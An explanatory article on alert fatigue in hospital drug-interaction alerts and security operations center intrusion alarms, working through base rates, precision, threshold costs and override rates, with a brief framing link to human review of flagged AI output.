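# Alert fatigue in hospitals and security operations centers, and what it implies for flagging AI output for human review

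## What alert fatigue is and how an alert reaches a person

Alert fatigue is a decline in people's appropriate responses to alerts when there are too many of them, or when they are too repetitive or too often wrong. An alert is a message from an automated detector that prompts a person to look at something or act on it, such as a box on a doctor's screen or a line in a security analyst's queue. The term grew out of "alarm fatigue", which, according to *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, researchers observed in aviation and nuclear power, two fields with high rates of false alarms. Much of the evidence now comes from hospitals and computer-security teams, but it also bears on the newer practice of flagging AI output for human review. Some operators of AI systems use software to flag a small part of what a model writes, or of what an AI agent (a program that takes actions on a user's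 behalf) does, for a person to check. These operators now face a problem that hospitals and security teams have had for years, which is that people may stop reading the flags.

### A drug warning and an intrusion alarm

A hospital doctor might order ibuprofen, a common painkiller, for a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Together the two drugs raise the risk of serious bleeding. The ordering software checks the new drug against the patient's medication list, using a table of drug pairs that interact. It finds a match and opens a box on the screen that names the pair and the danger. The doctor can cancel the order, pick another painkiller, or override the alert and go ahead with the order. Some systems require a reason before allowing an override.

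Software of this kind, called clinical decision support, warns or advises clinicians while they order, prescribe or dispense. It usually sits inside the electronic health record. Its alerts are either interruptive, breaking into the clinician's work, or passive, such as icons that someone has to notice. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. The doctors described alerts about interactions, allergies and doses, and reminders about matters such as resuscitation plans, which popped up when they ordered medication, opened a patient's chart or opened the system. Clinicians outside hospitals also receive many alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) reports that the median primary care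 clinician in a network of New York health centers received 966 drug alerts and 4,227 care reminders a year.

The intrusion alarm comes from *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), a field study that used a real company network in German-speaking Europe. A computer inside the network tried to reach a command-and-control server, which attackers use to send orders to infected computers. To connect, the computer first had to look up the server's address. The network's DNS sinkhole, which catches lookups of known malicious addresses, detected the attempt and blocked the connection. A central monitoring system then turned two logged events into one alert for a person to judge. Some weeks later, the researchers showed this case and five others to 12 of the company's analysts, with about five minutes for each case. Nine of the 12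 recognized the alert as genuine, but only five of those nine could give a valid reason.

Analysts like these work in a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's computer systems for attacks and investigates alarms. Moosmann and colleagues put the usual size at two to ten people. In larger SOCs, junior analysts triage alerts, deciding which deserve attention, and pass the serious ones to colleagues who investigate. The monitoring system is a SIEM (security information and event management), which gathers logs and alerts from many tools and applies rules to the combination. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, found that practitioners often use "alert" for the output of a single tool and "alarm" for what the SIEM produces by combining several. Both are alerts to the person who receives them. What that person may do about them varies.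 An analyst at a firm that monitors other companies' networks told the researchers that his team could notify the customer but had no authority to cut off any communication.

The doctor caused the event that triggered the alert, knows the patient, and is in the middle of another task when the alert arrives. The analyst reads alerts as a job, but they concern strangers' actions, and the explanation may be in information the analyst cannot see. One SOC that Alahmadi and colleagues visited spent time investigating a surge of unusual network traffic before learning that another team had installed a new security tool without telling anyone, including the networking staff at the next desks.

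### Four outcomes, five rates

Each time a detector checks a case, the case is either the thing sought or it isn't, and the detector either raises an alert or stays silent. Suppose the ordering software in a hospital checks 10,000 prescriptions in a month, and 100 of them would really endanger the patient. (The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.)

| | Dangerous order | Harmless order | Total |
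|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 (true alerts) | 990 (false alerts) | 1,080 |
| No alert | 10 (misses) | 8,910 (correct silences) | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Five rates follow from these counts:

- The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event is really present, before any test: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
- The detection rate is the share of real events that set off an alert: 90 of 100, or 90%. Medical papers call it sensitivity.
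- The miss rate is the share of real events that pass without one: 10 of 100, or 10%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alert: 990 of 9,900, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real event: 90 of 1,080, or about 8%. Medical papers call it positive predictive value.

The detector has a high detection rate but low precision, and the person who reads its alerts experiences only the precision. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities, explains the gap between the two rates by linking precision to the base rate.

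Much confusion in this literature comes from the denominator. Some authors divide false alerts by all harmless cases, others by all alerts, and both may call the result a false alarm rate. In the table, the first calculation gives 10% and the second 92%. An analyst who told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of his team's alarms were false positives was dividing by all alerts. His figure means that precision was 1%, and it doesn't measure how often harmless activity sets off an alarm. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), uses the term in a third way. Its formula for the false-positive rate counts the harmless alerts that an analyst wrongly labels malicious, so it measures the analyst's judgment, and the detector's own rate may be very different.

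The counts also depend on how one defines a "real event." Some false alerts are plain errors. One customer of a SOC in the Alahmadi study sold a product called a drop table, apparently a piece of folding furniture, and every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack that smuggles database commands (among them "drop table") into a website's input. The analysts could not switch the rule off because they needed it to detect actual attacks. Other alerts are accurate but useless. A rule that detects outdated versions of Java, a common software platform, fires correctly at every company that knowingly runs old versions. Analysts call these alerts benign triggers, and one interviewee thought they made up most of what he saw. Security researchers disagree about whether they belong in the false-alert cell. Similarly, when a hospital patient already takes two interacting drugs, a warning about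 the interaction is accurate but gives the doctor nothing new to act on.

### One name for a cause and an effect

Writers use "alert fatigue" for both a problem with the alerts and its effect on the people who read them, often without distinguishing the two. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) includes both in its definition, which says that false alerts overwhelm analysts, who therefore tend to miss actual attacks. The researchers tested scoring methods on eight sets of recorded alerts and measured how well each method ranked true alerts above false ones. Better ranking would very likely help a tired analyst, but the experiments did not measure the effect on analysts.

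Ndichu and colleagues offer the most formal definition in the security literature. A SOC has alert fatigue when any of three quantities exceeds a limit set by the site: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the analysts' false-positive rate, or the loss of accuracy since the start of a shift. The share of undecided alerts can rise even when nobody is fatigued. Uetz and colleagues describe an enterprise network where six rules in a single tool produced 15,060 alerts in a week. Reading them one by one, at five minutes each, would occupy more than 30 full-time analysts. Analysts can close many similar alerts together, so the real workload is smaller, but a team of ten would still leave a good part of the alerts unopened, even if nobody was tired.

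Medical writers also disagree over whether alert fatigue is a behavior or a mental state. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* defines it as a mental state that results when alerts take too much time and mental energy. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* includes higher override rates in its definition. The scoping review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* set out to produce one harmonized definition, which was difficult because a significant portion of its sources did not define the term.

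Whether a study finds alert fatigue can depend on how it defines the term. Ancker and colleagues separated two ideas that are usually treated together: cognitive overload, in which clinicians get more information than they have time to sort, and desensitization, in which people respond less to an alert as they see it repeatedly. They had records of 112 clinicians from 2010 to mid-2013, with more than a million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. To test for overload, they checked whether clinicians with more patients, sicker patients, more alerts per visit or more repeated alerts accepted fewer of them. To test for desensitization, they followed six newly launched reminders month by month. Clinicians accepted reminders less often when they received more per visit and when more were repeats, but the number of patients made no difference. Acceptance of the new reminders showed no steady decline.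 Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitization, but a researcher who had defined fatigue as declining response over time would have found none in these records.

In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what the field means by alert fatigue. They collected systematic reviews, reasonably assuming that anyone who had reviewed dozens of studies would have had to settle on a definition. They looked for an operational definition, meaning explicit criteria for deciding whether alert fatigue is present. Only one of the 22 reviews that qualified had one, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue, so it measured the suspected cause.

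The team then widened its aim to count every alert-related measure in the 22 reviews. Twelve reported the number of alerts, ten override rates, ten acceptance rates, seven precision, and six the detection rate. Only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Only one reported the miss rate, which is unsurprising, since finding misses means searching through cases that set off no alert. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint on drug-interaction alerts alone, likewise found high override rates and no consistent measure of fatigue.

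Ray and colleagues recommend defining alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained decrease in the rate of appropriate responses, relative to an established baseline, after controlling for other influences on how people respond. The word "appropriate" separates sensible dismissals from careless ones. The baseline separates people who have changed from people who never paid attention, and "sustained" rules out a bad week or a busy season. Ray and colleagues call the definition hypothetical, and nobody has yet validated it.

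### Why an override rate is not enough

Clinicians override drug alerts at very high rates, but this is weak evidence of fatigue, though many papers treat it as proof. In the invented table, a perfect doctor would accept the 90 true alerts and override the 990 false ones, for an override rate of 92%. A doctor who overrode 990 of the 1,080 alerts at random would have the same rate but would let through about 80 of the 90 dangerous orders.

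Real wards can come close to the first case. Pharmaceutical Press, a publisher for pharmacists, reports a study of an emergency department in which only 28 of 382 alerts over ten months were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90% of the alerts, and assessors judged their response appropriate in most cases.

Ray and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which drug-interaction alerts had the highest share of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. They argue that general fatigue should raise overrides for all types of alert alike. The uneven pattern suggests that doctors underrated interaction warnings in particular, perhaps because of poor design. If so, the remedy would be to show severity more clearly, and cutting the number of warnings might only lead to more missed interactions.

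Click data also don't show what a doctor was thinking before responding to an alert. Newton and colleagues found that some doctors quickly overrode alerts they still considered useful, because the alert had made them think for a moment. Others recognized an alert by its title or color and dismissed it unread. "It's so mindless," one said, yet doctors who worked this way often did not feel fatigued. The people who consistently felt fatigued were those working hard to interpret ambiguous alerts, though their response times could easily make them look like the most attentive staff on the ward. Newton and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask clinicians about their experience as well as count their clicks. Self-reports are incomplete too, because doctors cannot report alerts they have stopped noticing.

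The measure that Ray and colleagues propose avoids most of these problems, but it can be misleading when nearly all alerts are false. If the perfect doctor in the example started dismissing every alert, the rate of appropriate responses would fall only from 100% to 92%, even though every dangerous order the software caught would go through. Responses to true alerts therefore need to be counted separately, and someone qualified has to review the alerts afterward to establish which were true. A baseline can also be hard to establish. Junior doctors told Newton and colleagues that they learned how to treat alerts by watching coworkers dismiss them. If a new doctor picks up this habit in the first week, there is no earlier period of attentive responses to measure a decline against.

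## Why most alarms for rare events are false

With a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the ordering software in the invented hospital had a precision of only about 8%. If two other hospitals installed the same software and those two rates stayed the same, its precision would still vary with the base rate of dangerous prescriptions. At a hospital where 1,000 of every 10,000 prescriptions are dangerous, the software would raise 900 true alerts and 900 false ones, so half of its alerts would be true. At a hospital where only 10 in 10,000 are dangerous, it would raise 9 true alerts and 999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be true.

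People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge test results, an error called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and the test finds 99 of them. It also gives a positive result for 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, which is 9,999 people. A patient who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance (99 in 10,098) of being ill.

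Bayes' rule turns this counting into a formula. Let p be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Of all cases, a share p × d are real events that set off an alert, and a share (1 − p) × f are harmless cases that set one off. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

For the disease, this gives 0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.009999), or 0.98%. The same rule in another form is easier to reason with:

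true alerts / false alerts = p / (1 − p) × d / f

The first fraction depends only on how common the event is, and the second only on the detector. When the event is rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so about half of the alerts are true when the false-positive rate equals the base rate times the detection rate. If an event is present in one case in 10,000, even a detector that never misses it must raise a false alert on no more than about one harmless case in 10,000 for at least half of its alerts to be true. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) applies the same reasoning outside medicine and computing, to the inspection of structures.

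### Two intrusions in a million records

Axelsson asked how good an intrusion detector must be to be useful at a small site with a few dozen workstations and users and one security officer who also had other duties. He assumed that the site's computers wrote a million audit records a day (log entries of what users and programs did) and that there were up to two attempted intrusions a day. From an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave, he estimated that each would affect about ten records. So up to about 20 records in a million would belong to an intrusion, a base rate of about 2 in 100,000.

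A day's records can be grouped into 100,000 events of ten records each, two of which are intrusions. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector raises about one false alarm a day. If it catches both intrusions, the officer sees two true alerts and one false one, so precision is two thirds, which Axelsson gives as 66%. If it catches 70% of intrusions, the officer sees on average 1.4 true alerts for each false one, so precision is 1.4 / 2.4, or 58%.

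Suppose instead that the site decides it can live with 100 false alarms a day. That allows a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which sounds respectable. But at most 2 of the 102 daily alerts are then true, about 2%, by which time, he wrote, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off." The formula gives the following results for his site:

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision if the detector catches every intrusion | Precision if it catches 70% | Precision if it catches 50% |
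|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 every ten days | 95% | 93% | 91% |

At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, doubling the detection rate from 50% to 100% raises precision from 1% to 2%. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold then raises precision to 17%, and another tenfold cut raises it to 67%. This is because precision depends on d / f, the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. A detector that already catches half of all intrusions can at most double its detection rate, while its false-positive rate can fall by a factor of a thousand. Catching twice as many intrusions is very valuable, but it hardly helps the officer decide whether to believe an alert.

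On the same network, the detector is almost always right when it raises no alert, but a detector that never raised one would still classify 99.998% of events correctly. For this reason Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, rejects accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, as a measure of security tools. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the many events correctly left unflagged hide both the missed attacks and the false alarms.

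Axelsson then compared his requirement with the few published tests of real detectors. Anomaly detectors, which learn what is normal and raise an alert on departures from it, had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. The best signature detectors, which look for known patterns of attack, came close to meeting the requirement. At the rates of the weaker systems, between one alert in 10 and one in 1,000 would have been true. Even the good results were doubtful, because the most ambitious test used simulated traffic, and he suspected that the harmless traffic hardly changed between training and testing. In a shorter version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), he had already objected that the developers had trained their systems on data very similar to the test data.

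### Moving the threshold

Most detectors compute a score for each case and raise an alert when it reaches a threshold, so the choice of threshold partly determines how many cases they miss and how many false alarms they raise. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain this with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye. In their simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A doctor who treats every pressure of 30 or more as a sign of glaucoma will miss some diseased eyes and wrongly suspect some healthy ones. Lowering the threshold to 20 detects more of the diseased eyes but also wrongly flags more of the healthy ones. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence, such as a second kind of measurement, that makes the two groups overlap less.

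When an event is rare, catching a few more cases can mean many more false alarms. In another of their examples, a radiologist who acts on any mammogram with at least a 5% probability of cancer finds 80% of cancers and wrongly suspects 20% of healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% raises these figures to 95% and 50%. If one woman in a hundred has cancer, then among 10,000 women the lower threshold finds 15 more cancers and wrongly suspects 2,970 more healthy women, about 200 for each extra cancer, which is hard to see from the percentages alone.

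People deciding whether to report a problem apply a threshold even when nobody has chosen one. In the 1970s the US Air Force sent 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians looked for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents. Their false-positive rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. Swets and colleagues conclude that nobody was controlling the technicians' thresholds, and they found no sign in the literature that the industry had responded.

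### The best threshold when a miss costs more

Missing an intrusion usually costs far more than checking a false alarm, and decision theory has a simple rule for taking this into account. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost C, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Suppose the evidence in one case gives a probability q that the event is real. Staying silent then costs q × C on average, and raising an alert costs 1 − q. The alert is the cheaper choice when

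q ≥ 1 / (1 + C)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the detector should raise an alert when a case is at least 50% likely to be harmful. If a miss is 500 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 in 501, about 0.2%. So it can be right to raise an alert on a case that is almost certainly harmless. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. He adds that costs can include wasted time as well as money.

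The rule works only if q is a true probability for the place where the detector operates. Developers often train detectors on data in which attacks are far more common than in real traffic, because rare events give a model little to learn from. Elkan proved a formula for correcting the resulting scores when only the base rate has changed, which in effect multiplies the odds by the new base-rate odds divided by the old. If half of the training cases were attacks and a model gives a case a 99% probability of being one, or odds of 99 to 1, the corrected probability on Axelsson's network is only about 0.2%.

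Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, applied the cost rule to a complete detector. They took their base rate from a 1998 evaluation sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It simulated the network of an Air Force base and included 43 intrusion attempts among 660,000 network sessions in a day, or about 6.5 in 100,000. They let a miss cost 500 times as much as a false alarm and considered a detector with five possible settings. Measured in false alarms, the expected cost per session is (1 − p) × f + C × p × m, where m is the miss rate. Multiplying by the day's sessions gives these figures for the five settings:

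| False-positive rate | Detection rate | False alarms a day | Intrusions missed a day | Precision | Total cost a day, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100,000 | 60% | 13 | 17.2 | 66% | 8,613 |
| 5 in 100,000 | 66% | 33 | 14.6 | 46% | 7,343 |
| 7 in 100,000 | 68% | 46 | 13.8 | 39% | 6,926 |
| 10 in 100,000 | 70% | 66 | 12.9 | 31% | 6,516 |
| 15 in 100,000 | 72% | 99 | 12.0 | 24% | 6,119 |

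The last setting costs the least, although it has the lowest precision. Each day it produces 33 more false alarms than the setting above it and catches less than one more intrusion, but this lowers the total cost if a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. The stricter setting would cost less only if a miss cost less than about 38 times as much as a false alarm. Ulvila and Gaffney calculate that if more than 0.7% of sessions were intrusions, the lowest-cost policy would be to treat every session as one. On a network of this size, that would mean responding to about 655,000 harmless sessions a day.

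In theory, then, a high enough cost of misses can justify almost any number of false alarms. Ulvila and Gaffney include the responder's pay and the slowdown for users during an investigation in the cost of a false alarm, but they leave out the limits of the responder's attention. In their calculation, the ninety-ninth false alarm of the day costs the same as the first, and the person responds to a true alert just as reliably however many false ones surround it.

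Suppose the person acts on every true alert at the strictest setting, but overlooks one in five at the loosest because there are so many false ones. The site then stops 58% of intrusions at the loosest setting (80% of the 72% detected), compared with 60% at the strictest, and gets 86 more false alarms a day. The site would stop the same share at both settings if the person overlooked about one true alert in six at the loosest.

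In 2000, no experiments on intrusion detection had tested whether people really overlook that many. Axelsson drew instead on research in the control rooms of power stations, mills and ships, and concluded that most operators would have lost faith in a device long before half of its alarms were false. He also repeats old security lore, with a reference from 1948, that an intruder should try to get past an alarm system during working hours, because the guards are used to false alarms then. Swets and colleagues describe a similar conflict in the inspection of airplane wings. A missed crack can kill passengers, while a false alarm only costs money and causes inconvenience, which favors a loose threshold. But cracks are so rare that even moderate to strict thresholds tend to produce an unworkable number of false alarms.

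### What counts as one event

The base rate depends on what one counts, and Axelsson concedes that he "somewhat skirted" the issue by treating ten records as one event. If the detector judges each record separately, with the same false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it raises ten false alarms a day instead of one. The two intrusions set off 20 alerts, so precision is still two thirds. But if the software merges the alerts from each intrusion into one, and the false alarms are too scattered to merge, the officer sees two true alerts and ten false ones, which is a precision of 17%.

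Judging a larger unit, such as a user's whole day, does little to reduce false alarms because it raises the false-positive rate along with the base rate. The site has about two dozen users. If the two intrusions used two accounts, the base rate would be 2 in 24, or about 8%. However, each user's day contains more than 4,000 events, so at the original false-positive rate per event, an innocent user's day has about a 4% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. Over the 22 innocent users, that comes to about 0.9 false alarms a day, much the same as before.

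The officer does gain if the larger unit gives the detector more evidence. Axelsson notes that someone working under a stolen identity may leave far more than ten suspicious records. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* builds on this possibility by deriving how long a site should wait after a signal before acting, since responding to every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. In the paper's simulations, a simplified version of the policy did better than common alternatives, such as acting after a fixed number of signals. But waiting also gives a real intruder more time.

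Erbacher used the smallest practical unit, the packet, which is one of the small pieces computers split data into for sending. In 2011, the campus network he studied received 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. He assumed a false-positive rate of 0.37%, which he considered optimistic for detectors that don't rely on known signatures. At that rate, the network would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alerts an hour, it would need almost 37,000 analysts on every shift.

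No one would staff a network like that, and the calculation makes the strong assumption that someone examines every false alarm separately. Erbacher accepts that the problem is less severe for sessions than for packets, and he suggests that software could remove duplicate alerts before anyone sees them. But even if software merged every hundred false alarms into one, the network would still need about 370 analysts on a shift. He argues that only the order of magnitude matters, which seems right for detectors applied to raw packets. His figure is a much weaker estimate of the work in a real SOC. He cites a survey in which 37% of security executives at large firms received more than 10,000 alerts a month. Ten thousand a month is roughly 14 an hour, so these firms were not passing the raw output of such a detector to their staff.

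Researchers often play down the problem by arguing that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance. Erbacher's other objection is that studies routinely report the number of false alarms without examining what they are or how easily a person could rule them out. If he is right, nobody can tell from the published figures whether 100 false alarms a day would take an analyst ten minutes or a whole shift to review.

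### Whether intrusions are really so rare

Axelsson's two intrusions a day were a guess, and he called his probabilities subjective. The 43 attempts in the DARPA evaluation imply a base rate about three times his, but the organizers chose how many attacks to insert, so that rate doesn't measure how often real intrusions occur either. His conclusion does not depend on a precise figure. If the site had 20 intrusions a day, precision at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would rise from 2% to 17%, the same gain as cutting false alarms tenfold. It would take about 100 intrusions a day for half the alerts to be true. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers write more records while intrusions would probably not grow at the same rate.

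The base rate can also vary greatly within one population. Swets and colleagues describe HIV tests that manufacturers first supplied for screening donated blood. By one estimate, 30 in 100,000 low-risk donors had the virus, compared with 45,000 in 100,000 visitors to clinics that treated heroin addiction with methadone. The tests kept the same threshold for both groups, so a positive result was much more likely to be false among the donors. In a company screening its employees, about 0.3% of whom were infected, six of every seven people who tested positive would have been uninfected, even after a second, more exact test. These estimates date from around 1990, but the same reasoning applies to security, where a site can raise precision by aiming a detector at the accounts or machines that attackers are most likely to use.

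Published results often come from data in which attacks are common. Erbacher mentions a test set in which 40% of the cases were attacks. On that test set, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1% would produce alerts that are true 98% of the time, but at Axelsson's base rate only about one in 550 of its alerts would be true. Its developers could truthfully publish the 98% figure, and a buyer who expected the same accuracy in use would be badly disappointed. The published "false alarm rate" may not help the buyer either, since some of the papers that Erbacher checked calculate it from missed attacks, which set off no alarm.

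The formula also assumes a single false-positive rate for the whole detector, although real tools consist of many rules whose rates differ widely. Ulvila and Gaffney consider a method of spotting hijacked programs whose inventors claimed that it raised no false alarms. Nobody had measured its detection rate, so Ulvila and Gaffney assumed that it would catch 30% of attacks. If the inventors were right, every alert would be true at any base rate, and responding would always be worthwhile. Rules like that are narrow and miss most of the attacks a site fears. Axelsson notes that making a rule more general, so that it catches new variations of an attack, also increases its false alarms.

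## How clinicians respond to drug-interaction alerts

Drug-interaction alerts, such as a warning about taking warfarin with ibuprofen, come from rules that differ widely in how often they are right, as do the rules in intrusion detectors. Most hospitals buy their drug-interaction rules. Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues (2022) note in *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* that a few database publishers supply the rules behind the alerts in most American settings. A family doctor and an intensive care specialist may therefore get the same warning about very different patients.

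### How the software decides to warn

The publisher's database lists pairs of drugs, typically with the possible harm, a severity grade and advice such as repeating a blood test. When a doctor prescribes an eleventh drug to a patient already taking ten, there are ten new pairs to check. The doctor sees a warning only if the database lists one of those pairs with a severity grade that the hospital has chosen to show.

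The look-up needs only the names of two drugs. It often doesn't account for the dose, the patient's blood results, or whether the patient has taken both drugs for years without trouble. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) collected doctors' reasons for overriding alerts from 23 studies of medication alerts. Some doctors said the medication list was out of date. Others said the patient would take the combination only briefly, that the route of administration made an interaction unlikely, or that the patient had already tolerated both drugs. If they were right, a fuller check would have prevented the alert.

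*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts from a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021, all for interactions graded "very severe", the most serious category. A single combination accounted for 49.8% of them, a newer blood-thinning tablet together with low-molecular-weight heparin, an injected blood thinner. Giving both at once raises the risk of bleeding, but doctors also order one when they are about to stop the other. The study attributed false alerts to a screening interval that was too broad, which can make two drugs look simultaneous when one replaces the other, and to missing patient data such as the QTc, a measurement from a heart tracing. Some pairs are dangerous because both drugs lengthen the QTc, which can set off a fatal heart rhythm. Software that cannot read the QTc gives the same warning for a patient with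 a safe value as for one close to the danger point.

*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a 2024 rapid review from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cites an analysis of 17 studies in which the precision of medication alerts ranged from 8% to 83%, mostly between 20% and 40%. The best results came from systems that used facts about the patient, such as other illnesses or laboratory results. The systems detected between 38% and 91% of the problems they were meant to catch.

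These precision figures are much higher than a typical intrusion detector's, partly because an alert can count as "clinically relevant" even when the order contains no error. AHRQ cites an estimate that 1.7% of prescriptions from American pharmacies contain an error, and only about 0.1% contain a clinically important one.

### Why weak interactions stay in the databases

A publisher risks more by omitting a doubtful interaction than by listing it. If an omitted pair later harms a patient, the patient's lawyers can ask why the software gave no warning. Listing a pair that hardly ever harms anyone takes a few seconds of doctors' time per alert, and the publisher loses nothing. By the cost rule for setting a threshold, the publisher should therefore list even pairs with a tiny chance of harm. A hospital that counted its doctors' time and attention would choose a much higher threshold.

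Vendors also sharply limit how far hospitals can modify the alerts after the sale, because they worry about being sued if a hospital removes a warning that could have prevented a harmful error. So hospitals often can't do much about the alerts they know their doctors find useless.

Greenberg and Ridgely (2011) argue in *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk* that too many warnings may increase a physician's exposure to malpractice claims. In a law review article, they explain that doctors who receive many insignificant interaction alerts may ignore them or turn them off, and that the software's audit trail records this. After an injury, a lawyer could use that record to show that the warning appeared and the doctor dismissed it. On this view, a publisher that lists every interaction protects itself but may increase its customers' legal risk.

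Legal argument can explain the motive, but it cannot show how many entries exist because of it, and there are other reasons for long lists. Villa Zapata and colleagues cite earlier studies that found wide disagreement among experts about what counts as a "major" interaction. When experts disagree, listing the pair is easier to defend than leaving it out.

Long lists of warnings would matter less if doctors could spot the serious ones at a glance. Aaron Kesselheim, a physician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, said in HealthExec's *Q&A* on alert fatigue that most systems do not distinguish trivial warnings from life-threatening ones.

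Government policy helped these databases spread quickly. A 2009 law gave American hospitals and doctors incentives to adopt certified electronic records, and the program's second stage required them to keep interaction and allergy checks switched on throughout the reporting period. According to AHRQ, the share of non-federal acute care hospitals with certified records rose from 59% to 97% between 2013 and 2014. The best-known early successes of decision support came from hospitals that built their own software and adjusted it to their own patients, but most systems now come from vendors and are less tailored. At one group of clinics that replaced its own system with a commercial one, the number of interruptive interaction alerts rose about sixfold.

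### How often clinicians override

Three reviews of published studies give the main estimates for interaction alerts:

- Villa Zapata and colleagues collected 34 studies, 22 of them American, and found override rates from 55% to 98%. They did not calculate an average.
- For *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a Brazilian team pooled 16 studies and estimated that physicians override 90% of alerts, with a 95% confidence interval from 85% to 95%.
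- O'Sullivan and colleagues, whose preprint had not been peer reviewed when they posted it in November 2025, included 44 studies and estimated a pooled rate of 79.8%, with an interval from 73.0% to 86.7%. Individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

The two pooled figures differ by ten points, and neither is a good forecast for a particular hospital. A confidence interval of this kind describes the uncertainty about the average across studies, and the results of individual studies vary much more. In the 16-study analysis, I², which estimates the share of variation between studies that is not due to chance, was 100%. In studies with tens of thousands of alerts, chance moves a percentage so little that I² comes out near 100% even when results differ by only a few points, but the results in the literature differ by more than 40 points.

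According to all three reviews, clinicians override most interaction alerts in almost every setting studied. The largest data set that Villa Zapata and colleagues found had about 3.1 million alerts from ten American sites, and clinicians overrode 91% of them. Override rates above 90% also occur outside the United States. Physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts (92.2%) in 2020, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023).

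### Why the rates differ so much

Some of the variation in override rates comes from how researchers count overrides. In the table that Villa Zapata and colleagues compiled, two studies each cover 24,849 alerts over 36 months in outpatient practices at two Massachusetts sites. They almost certainly cover the same alerts, yet the table gives an override rate of 60% for one and 55% for the other. The 55% rate, the lowest in the review, therefore depends partly on the definition of an override.

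A broader definition of an override can raise the measured override rate. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override, because many physicians canceled an order after an alert and then prescribed the same thing again. A study that counted only the first response would have recorded those cases as accepted alerts.

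The choice of alerts matters too. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) reports that clinicians accepted 40% of the 24,849 alerts, a high rate for this field. The alerts came from primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had screened their list to remove clinically unimportant warnings. But some of the 16 studies in the Brazilian analysis found high override rates even after large cuts in the number of alerts.

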